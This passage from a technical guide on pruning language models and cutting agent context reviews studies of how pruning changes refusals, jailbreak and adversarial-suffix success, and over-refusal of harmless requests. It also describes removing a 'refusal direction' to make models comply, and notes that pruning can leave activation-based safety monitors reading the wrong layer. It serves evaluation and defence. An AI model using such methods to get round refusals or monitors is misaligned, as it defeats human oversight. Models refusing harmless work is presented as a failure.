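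The sparsity steps should be close enough together to show where accuracy drops sharply. Steps of ten points from 10% to 60%, plus 2:4 if the hardware supports it, are enough for most purposes. Lucas and colleagues pruned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters using web text, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 82.2% at 30% sparsity to 34.6% at 40%. A single test at 30% would have missed this drop. *OBC-Prune* (2026) tested sparsities from 10% to 90% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With three of the four kinds of calibration data, accuracy fell below 5% between 60% and 70% sparsity. With the fourth, which weights reasoning by its effect on the outcome, accuracy did not fall below 5% until 80% sparsity, but it was already down to about 6% at 70%.

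Each step needs repeated runs. For models that sample their output, four runs per problem is a sensible start. The pruning should be repeated with at least three different samples of calibration text, and any healing run needs several seeds. The unpruned model should go through the same repeats, since it will not solve exactly the same problems each time. Repeats do not make up for having too few problems. At 30% accuracy, a single pass through 30 problems has a standard error of about 8 points. To detect a fall from 70% to 65% at two standard errors, we need roughly 700 problems per model, or fewer if we compare the models problem by problem.

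The last comparison is with a smaller dense model that uses the same memory and computing time, preferably from the same family. Matching the number of non-zero weights only approximates this, because the sparse model also stores their positions and may write longer answers. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight Qwen model at 50% sparsity, calibrated on its own reasoning, scored 91.0% on MATH-500 in 85 minutes. The dense model with 7 billion weights scored 93.6% in 23 minutes. On LiveCodeBench the pruned model was ahead, 42.4% to 37.4%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points on each score. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-weight model at 50% sparsity and the dense 8-billion-weight model both scored 96.2% on MATH-500. The comparison should also include a 4-bit version of the original model, since it may beat both.

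## Checking how a pruned model refuses and complies

A pruned model can pass tests of code, maths and tool use and still answer requests that the original model declined. When researchers removed half of a model's weights in one shot, it usually complied with more harmful requests, but removing a fifth changed little. Some studies, however, found that pruning made a model safer. The studies differ in models, prompts, how much they pruned, and how they score a reply that is neither a refusal nor a usable answer.

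### Light pruning as a defence

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported an early result in favour of pruning. They wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as cybercrime and hate speech, and placed each inside ten jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by giving it a character to play. They sent the 2,250 prompts to three chat models with 7 billion weights each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, without healing.

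LLaMA-2 and Vicuna refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%. LLaMA-2's refusal rate increased by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, but at 30% sparsity it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral, which refused least before pruning, barely changed. Hasan and colleagues counted every reply that attempted the task as a successful jailbreak, even if the attempt was poor, so the increase at 20% reflects real refusals.

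Hasan and colleagues say in their introduction that pruning 10–30% of the weights helps, but in their main results the benefit peaks at 20% and is lower at 30%. A third test, which used far fewer prompts than the main results, ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to the end of a request. GCG succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned model, and on five, four, none and four at sparsities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They report p = 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09. A real benefit would also be unlikely to vanish at 40%.

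Attention accounts for about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 6% of the model. The benefit also depends on the prompts. When Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, into their jailbreaks, the unpruned LLaMA-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720. Compared with the unpruned model, it refused seven more at 20% sparsity and four fewer at 30%. They suggest that light pruning sharpens attention, so the cover story distracts the model less from the harmful request inside it. If so, the effect should be smaller for harmful requests without a cover story.

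### Attack success at 50% sparsity

The untampered control models that Egashira and colleagues pruned give a broader picture. They sent each model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
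|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 17.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.0 | – | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.0 | – | 3.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

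At 20% sparsity, no method changed the rate by more than 1.7 percentage points in any of the seven models. At 50%, SparseGPT and Wanda more than doubled it for Qwen2.5-7B, and the 2:4 pattern did more harm than unstructured pruning in almost every case. Pruning affected the two larger Qwen models much less, as is often true of larger models on ability tests, but Wanda with 2:4 still raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 3.0% to 13.3%.

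Magnitude pruning at 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 7.7% to 5.7%, a difference of about six replies out of 300. The pruned model also solved none of the programming or maths problems in its ability tests, so it probably could not have written a detailed harmful answer even if it did not try to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B also had a lower attack success rate after pruning and lost nearly all of its ability, so comparing attack success rates alone would make the most damaged model look the safest.

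After 2:4 pruning, all five of the models with 7 to 9 billion weights complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. With SparseGPT's 2:4 version, for example, OLMo-2's attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 17.0%, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.5% to 8.7%. If pruning had simply made the models more willing to answer, they should have refused fewer harmless requests, so the increase in both errors indicates that they had become worse at matching their response to the request.

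### How a broken answer is scored

Researchers commonly score replies in one of two ways. Phrase matching searches the reply for wording such as "I cannot" and counts anything without it as compliance. A harmfulness judge, usually another language model, reads the reply and rates its content. The two methods agree on clear refusals and on detailed harmful answers, but they can disagree on the replies that a damaged model is likely to produce:

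| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase matching | Harmfulness judge |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in standard wording | Refusal | Attack failed |
| A refusal in unusual wording | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| Gibberish | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| Numbered steps without usable detail | Attack succeeded | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| A detailed, usable answer | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |

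Differences in scoring may explain why magnitude pruning looks safe in one study and dangerous in another. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used phrase matching to score replies to 100 harmful requests. Magnitude pruning to 50% raised the attack success rate of LLaMA-2-7B Chat from 16% to 60%. Some of the additional successes could be replies too garbled to contain either a refusal or usable information. The two studies also used different models, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

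The format of the prompt made an even larger difference. Chhabra and Khalili also tested an attack that varies how the model samples its output, with and without the markers that LLaMA-2's chat format puts around a user's message. Without the markers, the attack succeeded 27% of the time on the original model and about 50% after magnitude pruning. With them, the rates were 0.6% and 1%. The lower rates are more relevant to a model deployed behind a chat interface that always adds the markers.

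Pruning can make the same model safer on one set of harmful queries and less safe on another. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Pruning LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its share of safe replies from 82.0% to 57.2% on FigStep but raised it from 60.4% to 71.8% on JailbreakV-28K. Averaged over three sets of queries, LLaVA's share fell from 78.0% to 70.4%, while that of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, rose from 86.6% to 94.4%. All the queries were harmful, so a model that answered every one with a refusal or garbled text would score 100%.

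A harmfulness judge can also score an answer on its form rather than its content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes replies from models pruned to reduce harmful behaviour. Many had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but were vague where the working details should have been, and others stopped before reaching anything usable. These replies would count as safety failures if the judge scores whether the model tried to comply, but not if it scores whether the answer would help someone cause harm. Both measures are useful, but a report should give them separately.

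### Refusals after removing layers

The four small depth-pruned models described earlier also lost much of their tendency to refuse. Dhoka and colleagues gave each model 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar, all from XSTest. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

The study scored replies by phrase matching and did not judge whether the compliant answers were harmful. A model that could barely write a valid function call may also have written many useless answers to unsafe requests. Dhoka and colleagues checked how well the phrase list recognised refusals. One of them labelled 240 replies without seeing which model had written them, and the list agreed with 92% of the labels. It missed 12% of the refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little higher than reported. They had also found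 that the program initially missed refusals in which Llama-3.2 wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, because the list used straight ones.

Healing often restored refusals of unsafe requests but also increased refusals of harmless ones, or reduced over-refusal but led the model to answer more unsafe requests. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which over-refused badly even before pruning. The balanced score is the average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. This score and the approximate figures below are calculated from the published ratios.

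| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Healed with equal shares of data | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed with more data for the worst losses | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Healed with the planner's mixture | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The unpruned model and the model healed with the planner's mixture have almost the same balanced score, but the unpruned model refuses half of the harmless requests, while the healed model answers half of the unsafe ones. The difference comes from the training data. When the healing data was split equally among the groups, it included harmful requests with the original model's replies, so the pruned model learned to copy that model's over-refusal. The planner's mixture included none of these examples.

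SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off. After healing with equal shares, it refused 75% of unsafe requests and 21% of harmless ones. With one version of the planner, it refused 43% and 8%. Before choosing the healing data, an engineer has to decide which kind of error the application can tolerate, because a single safety score does not show the trade-off.

### Pruning meant to make a model safer

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Wei and colleagues traced refusals to a small share of the network and found that removing as little as 3% of the weights can compromise safety. Ordinary pruning scores may not protect these weights, because the calibration text may contain no harmful requests.

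Including refusals in the calibration data can help preserve them after pruning. Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-3-8B Instruct to 50% sparsity with Wanda, calibrating once on ordinary instructions and once on harmful instructions paired with refusals. Attacks that add adversarial text to a request succeeded 1% of the time on the original model, 13% after ordinary calibration and 4% after calibration on refusals. But the calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the protection may be weaker against other kinds of requests. Chhabra and Khalili also propose restoring part of the model's refusal mechanism after compression, and report no statistically significant loss of performance from doing so.

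Pruning can also target harmful behaviour directly. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compare how active each weight is when the model writes unsafe and safe replies, then remove the weights most involved in the unsafe replies. They prune in small steps and measure the effect as they go, aiming to keep both general ability and the tendency to refuse. In total, they remove only about 3% of the weights.

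On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of Mistral-7B rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. To measure unsafe replies, Si and colleagues counted those that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, flagged and that contained no refusal phrase. They measured over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and had a model rate replies to ordinary prompts from 1 to 10. The arrows run from the original model to the pruned one:

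| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned version | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

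The method reduced unsafe replies in every model, by more than chance is likely to explain. Si and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but usefulness ratings fell in all six models, and over-refusal doubled in Mistral-7B. A simpler version, which removed 3% of the weights in one uniform pass, shows that a model can appear safer because it has become less capable. It halved the unsafe rate, to 11.2%, but lowered the usefulness rating to 2.70.

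Four automated jailbreak attacks also succeeded less often on the pruned Mistral-7B, at rates of 1% to 22%, compared with 46% to 54% on the original. These figures depend on Llama Guard, which caught only 69% of unsafe content in a test by its developer, Meta, so the true unsafe rates may be higher both before and after pruning. The method doesn't make the model more efficient. At 3% sparsity, even a one-bit mask takes more memory than pruning saves, and the pruned model answered at the same speed as the original.

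To make a model faster, Patel and colleagues build on probe pruning, which runs a small sample of the input partway through the network and then selects which channels (groups of weights that share an input) to skip for that batch of prompts. They add a check that compares the activity in this sample with stored activity from harmful and harmless prompts. If it is more similar to the activity from harmful prompts, the program keeps a reserved set of the channels that are most active on such prompts. They assume that these include the channels involved in refusing.

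They tested this on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial and harmless prompts, after removing 30% of the channels in the layers they pruned. LLaMA-2-7B Chat refused 57% of the time with their method, compared with 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random channel removal. On Gemma-3-12B, the relative improvement over probe pruning was smaller, at 13%.

Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model as perfect and compare the others with it, so their accuracy results don't show how much of the original model's safety survived. Some of their figures also conflict. For LLaMA-2 at this setting, the new method reduced wrongly accepted prompts from 35.3% to 21.6% in the text, but from 31.3% to 25.4% in the table. Both versions favour the new method, by 13.7 percentage points in the text and 5.9 in the table.

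The two methods seem to rest on conflicting assumptions. Si and colleagues remove weights that are active during unsafe replies, while Patel and colleagues keep channels that are active on harmful prompts. The assumptions may be compatible because Si and colleagues measure activity only while the model writes its answer, whereas Patel and colleagues measure it while the model reads the request. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so weights that are active during reading may be worth keeping even if some that are active during writing are not.

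Li and colleagues protect the model's response to a safety prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. They keep the weights whose inputs grow when the prompt is present and remove the others. At 50% sparsity, LLaVA gave safe replies to 83.5% of harmful queries, compared with 70.4% after pruning with Wanda and 78.0% for the unpruned model with the same prompt. Because the tests included the safety prompt, they give little evidence of what the pruned model would do if the harness dropped it from the context.

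### Do harmful and harmless prompts become harder to tell apart?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, suggest why pruning might weaken refusals. A model represents each prompt as a set of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, and harmful and harmless prompts occupy different regions. Huang and colleagues argue that pruning shrinks the gap between these regions, so that a jailbreak looks more like an ordinary request to the model. Their experiments compare quantized models, however, so they do not test this claim about pruning.

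A simple calculation illustrates what the claim would predict. Suppose we score each prompt on a single scale, the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, and the model refuses every prompt on the harmful side of the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the model misjudges 2.3% of each group. If pruning reduces the gap to three standard deviations, it misjudges 6.7% of each, so unsafe compliance and over-refusal rise together. If pruning had only made the model more reluctant to refuse, unsafe compliance would rise and over-refusal would fall.

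The 2:4 models in Egashira and colleagues' tests fit this prediction, because both errors rose in all five. In the depth-pruning study, balanced scores on XSTest fell from 0.73–0.85 to 0.57–0.72, where 0.5 means that the model treats both kinds of request alike. The pruned models' behaviour therefore distinguishes the two kinds of request less well. The internal gap may not have shrunk, though, because a model might still recognise a harmful request but no longer produce a coherent refusal.

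The nearest internal test comes from Chhabra and Khalili. They start from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal numbers:

```
refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts
```

Removing this direction makes a model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Both effects persisted after 50% compression in every model Chhabra and Khalili tested, so the mechanism had survived. The most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than before in four of the five pruned models, but from the same layer and position in the four quantized models.

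They connect this shift to the loss of safety, but the evidence is weak. When they pruned Llama-3 on ordinary instructions, the position stayed the same, yet the model was easier to attack than the version pruned on refusals, whose position had moved. They also measured attack success only in pruned models whose direction had changed in some way, so they had no unchanged group for comparison.

Li and colleagues plotted LLaVA-style representations for another vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and saw a clearer separation after their safety-oriented pruning. However, the plot compares prompts with and without a safety instruction, and it uses t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances between groups. A direct test would measure the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, divided by their spread, in the same layers at several sparsities. The narrower gap remains a plausible but unconfirmed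 explanation until someone reports that measurement alongside refusal and over-refusal rates.

### Interpretability tools on a pruned model

Some developers monitor a model's internal activity as well as its replies. Pruning may invalidate these monitors because they were fitted to the original weights. For example, because of the shift in the refusal direction, a detector that reads a particular layer and token position could be reading the wrong ones after pruning, even though the model still has a working refusal direction.

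The sparse autoencoder is a widely used tool, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested autoencoders on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They used the fraction of variance unexplained, which is zero for a perfect copy, to measure how badly an autoencoder reproduces the model's internal numbers.

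They found that existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma models still worked on versions pruned with Wanda, and conclude that people can keep using them up to 50% sparsity. The perplexities from the same study make that conclusion hard to accept for the smaller model:

| Model and pruning | Variance unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, unpruned | 0.011 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
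| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unpruned | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 50% | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |

At 50% sparsity, the autoencoder accounts for almost 98% of the variance in a Gemma 3 model that can no longer predict text. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that the features have kept their meaning or that the model still works. The Gemma 2 result at 30% sparsity is better evidence for reusing an autoencoder, since both measures changed only slightly. But the unpruned model's perplexity of 410 is implausibly high, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to a probable mismatch in context length.

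Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models and looked for matching features. At 50% sparsity, 71% of the features in Llama 3.2 1B had a close match after Wanda pruning and 51% after magnitude pruning. Rarely active features matched much more often than common ones. In Llama after Wanda pruning at 50%, 91% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 23% of the most common fifth. The researchers suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones.

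Rare features could also match simply because training moved them less, if both autoencoders in a pair started from the same values. The comparisons between original and pruned models used a common reference seed, while two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would help to separate this explanation from an effect of pruning. In a further test, the best-matched features had no more influence on the model's output than the worst-matched ones, so whether a feature survives pruning is a poor guide to its importance.

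*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to compare three ways of getting an autoencoder for a pruned model: keeping the original, training a new one on the pruned model, and pruning the original. Whichever option a developer chooses, reconstruction error alone is not enough to check a safety monitor. The developer should also run known harmful and harmless prompts through the pruned model and confirm that the monitor still separates them.

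### Truthfulness, bias and calibration

A model can become less trustworthy in ways that refusal rates don't measure. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hasan and colleagues found that the unpruned LLaMA-2 Chat scored 45.6% and the pruned versions scored between 45.0% and 45.8%, so light pruning had no clear effect. Over the same range of pruning, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 19.7% to 15.5%. They note that other evaluations have found that Wanda harms truthfulness. They pruned at most 30% of the attention weights, or about a tenth of the model, so we can infer little from their result about 50% sparsity.

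Chhabra and Khalili cite a 2024 comparison by Hong and colleagues in which quantized models did much better than pruned ones on several measures of safety and trustworthiness. This is another reason to consider a quantized version when choosing how to compress a model.

Bias and calibration need their own tests, because a pruned model could keep its refusal rate and its TruthfulQA score while becoming overconfident or treating groups of people less equally. Calibration here means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and is unrelated to the calibration data used for pruning. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers, about 90% of them should be correct. To test for bias, an engineer can change only the group mentioned in a prompt and compare the replies before and after pruning.

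### Testing the version that will run

Safety results for the original model do not carry over to its pruned version, and they would not reveal the kind of tampering that Egashira and colleagues studied. The final test should therefore use the exact weights that will be deployed, after pruning, healing and any quantization, with the same chat format, system prompt and sampling settings as in deployment.

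The test needs harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and the unpruned model should answer both sets too. It also needs some jailbreaks, since a model may refuse plain requests reliably but fail when they come inside a story. Each reply to a harmful request should go into one of these groups:

| Group | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Clear refusal | The trained behaviour survived |
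| Harmful and usable answer | A safety failure |
| Attempt without usable detail | Willingness to comply, limited by ability |
| Incoherent reply | Damage, with no evidence of safety |

An increase in the last two groups is a warning even if attack success stays low, because healing, a better prompt or several attempts could restore the missing ability without restoring the refusal. If the model will be healed later, the engineer must repeat the test afterwards, because training it to write coherent answers again may also make its harmful answers usable.

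For harmless requests, the engineer should count refusals, useful answers and broken answers separately. Toxicity scores can't replace these counts. Patel and colleagues saw toxicity fall at high levels of pruning, but they point out that this may be because the text became flatter and less coherent.

As with the ability tests, small changes take many prompts to detect. Detecting a rise in attack success from 8% to 12% at two standard errors takes about 450 harmful requests per model. A person should also read a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which model wrote them. This would reveal whether the classifier counts gibberish as compliance, or misses every refusal because of how an apostrophe is typed.

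## Choosing what to cut from a long context

An engineer prunes a model once, before anyone uses it, but a harness may have to cut an agent's context several times in a single task, each time before it is clear what the agent will need next. The methods for choosing what to cut differ in what they keep, how much compute they use and how easily the agent can recover the removed text.

### What each method removes

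The simplest method keeps only the latest steps. A step is one round of the agent's loop: the model's reasoning, its tool request and the tool's output. The harness counts back from the newest step until it reaches a limit, then deletes everything older except the system prompt. This takes no extra model call, but it selects steps only by age. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, point out that this can delete the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using.

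Keeping the head and the tail preserves the opening of the conversation, where the task and most rules are, along with the latest steps, and deletes everything in between. A less aggressive version deletes outwards from the middle of the history only until the context fits, so some early steps remain too. A harness can shorten a single long output the same way, for instance by keeping the first and last hundred lines of a build log.

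Blanking replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and requests. The context still shows that the agent read a file, but not what the file contained.

To summarise the history, the harness adds an instruction to the end of it and has a model write a shorter account. The agent then continues from the system prompt, the summary and the last few steps. Unlike the other methods, summarising can introduce false statements.

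Semenov and Dorofeev remove context in structured units. Their agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and lists the explorations that each action relied on. When the context exceeds a budget, a fixed procedure removes the oldest finished actions first, because their effects are already in the files. It can cut an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within an exploration, it deletes the reasoning first, then search results, then file contents and command outputs, and finally everything except a one-line description. It never deletes the user's text.

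The simplest form of KV cache eviction is a sliding window, which keeps the entries for the latest few thousand tokens. Many models become incoherent once the first tokens drop out of the window. Because attention weights add up to one, the model has to put the weight somewhere even when nothing in the context is relevant, and trained models tend to put it on the first few tokens. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks. Keeping about four of them along with the window restores fluency, but the cache still drops everything in between, which can include a rule that starts at token 300.

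Heavy-hitter eviction adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, plus the most recent ones. If five old tokens have totals of 6.0, 0.4, 2.1, 0.3 and 1.5 and there is room for three, it evicts the second and fourth. Tokens that state a fact the model hasn't used yet may have low totals, so this method can evict them shortly before they become important.

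| Method | What survives | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest steps only | System prompt, recent steps | None at the time of the cut | Reload from a saved transcript |
| Head and tail | Opening, recent steps | None at the time of the cut | Reload from a saved transcript |
| Cut the middle | Opening, some early steps, recent steps | None at the time of the cut | Reload from a saved transcript |
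| Blank old outputs | Messages, reasoning, requests, recent outputs | The context keeps growing | Run the tool again or reload the output |
| Summarise | What the summary states, recent steps | A model call and possible errors | Reload from a saved transcript |
| Evict structured units | User's text, current work, explorations still in use | The agent has to label its work | Reread the files or reload |
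| Sinks and sliding window | First few tokens, recent tokens | None at the time of the cut | Recompute from the text |
| Heavy hitters | Most-attended tokens, recent tokens | Keeping running totals | Recompute from the text |

A saved transcript helps only if the agent knows that something is missing. *CTXAgent* (2026) therefore gives every shortened output an identifier, which the agent can pass to a recall tool to get the full text back. Running a tool again is less reliable, because the file or web page may have changed.

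Cutting text can also make the remaining input more expensive. Many providers use prefix caching, which means they store the KV cache for the beginning of a request and charge less when the next request begins the same way. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity Trap* that cached input can be ten times cheaper. Any change to the text invalidates the cache for everything after it. A harness that deletes the oldest step at every turn therefore loses nearly the whole discount, so cutting a large batch occasionally is better.

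### One session, three methods

Suppose a session opens with 5,000 tokens, made up of a 2,000-token system prompt and a 3,000-token message from the user. The message describes a bug and adds, "Don't change anything in the payments folder." Each step adds 3,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are tool output. That is close to the 84% share that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured for a coding agent. The limit is 155,000 tokens, and the agent reaches it after 50 steps:

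```
5,000 + 50 × 3,000 = 155,000
```

We now cut the context in three ways, each time keeping the last ten steps in full.

Keeping only the latest steps leaves the system prompt and 30,000 tokens of recent work, for a total of 32,000 tokens. This removes the user's message and the rule in it. Keeping the head as well would have preserved both and added 3,000 tokens.

Blanking leaves the opening, ten full steps, and 40 steps of about 520 tokens each (500 of reasoning and requests, plus a 20-token placeholder). The context then totals 55,800 tokens and still contains the rule word for word.

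Replacing the user's message and the first 40 steps with a 2,000-token summary shrinks the context to 34,000 tokens. The summary is less than 2% as long as the 123,000 tokens it replaces, and the rule stays in the context only if the summary restates it.

| Method | Tokens after the cut | Further steps before the context is full | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest steps only | 32,000 | 41 | Gone |
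| Blank old outputs | 55,800 | 190 | In the user's original message |
| Summarise | 34,000 | 40 | Only in the summary, if at all |

Blanking leaves the most text but lasts longest, provided the harness keeps blanking one old output per step. The context then grows by only 520 tokens each time, but a very long session still eventually needs another method.

Blanking from the start also saves money while the context is still far from the limit. Over the first 50 steps, the uncut session sends 3.9 million input tokens and the session with blanking sends 2.0 million, counting the context resent at each step.

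### Why less text can give better results

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models used information near the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Harness as an Asset* (2026) links the uneven use of long inputs to the softmax step in attention, where each added token slightly reduces the weight on the others.

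A simple example shows how large this effect could be. If one relevant token scores 8 points higher than every other token, it gets e⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of each. It then receives 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, 23% among 10,000, and only 3% among 100,000. Real models have many attention heads and can learn sharper scores, so the decline may be less steep. Text that resembles the relevant passage is a bigger problem, because ten other tokens with the same high score would cut the relevant token's share to 9% or less at any context length.

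"Lost in the Middle" measured how well models use text in the middle of a long context. Its finding isn't enough reason to cut the middle of an agent's history, because the agent may still need what is there.

Later studies measured the effect of length rather than position. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though all the relevant information was still present. Results from recent agents are less one-sided. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that the agent must resolve with fixes that pass the project's tests. The model solved 59.8% with a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three summaries, and 59.5% with an uncut window of 160,000 tokens.

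A smaller model did better with the longer context. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with either 128K tokens of context and no summaries or 32K tokens with summaries. The longer context raised its score from 45.8% to 49.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.7% to 49.2% on a set of search questions. A shorter context therefore helps only when the benefit of removing distractions exceeds the harm from losing information.

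Old text can also be out of date. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports tests of an agent that fills in expense reports. With the whole history in its context, the agent fully completed 71.0% of tasks. The history contained old copies of the form, which led the agent to act on values that had since changed. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised the completion rate to 79.0%, but the agent sometimes lost track of what it had entered and stopped too early. Adding a short summary of earlier progress raised the rate to 91.6%.

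When spending is capped, some of the gain from cutting context may instead come from being able to afford more steps. *ContextWeaver* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26 coding tasks with a cap of $3 per task. The model solved 72.3% with a sliding window and 67.9% with its full history, a difference within the variation between runs. It averaged 58 steps with the window and 34 without, at about the same cost per task.

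### Blanking or summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared blanking with summarising on SWE-bench Verified, using a coding agent that could take up to 250 turns. Both methods kept the last ten turns in full, and the summariser ran whenever another 21 turns had accumulated. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Uncut | Blanked | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
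| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In most rows, blanking halves the cost, as in our example session, and solves about as many tasks as summarising. The margins of error are around 4 points, so the small differences mean little. The last row is an important exception. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces success, but by their own test, both methods do so for the thinking version of Gemini.

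Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with blanking. The researchers suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. The summary calls made up at most 7.2% of the total cost.

The number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved to OpenHands, another coding harness, keeping ten turns worked badly, but keeping 58 worked as well as summarising. OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten turns may contain little useful work.

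The best result came from a combined method that blanked old outputs from the start and summarised only after 43 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than blanking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks, but that is about one task in a sample of 50. With the original 21-turn schedule, the combination was more expensive.

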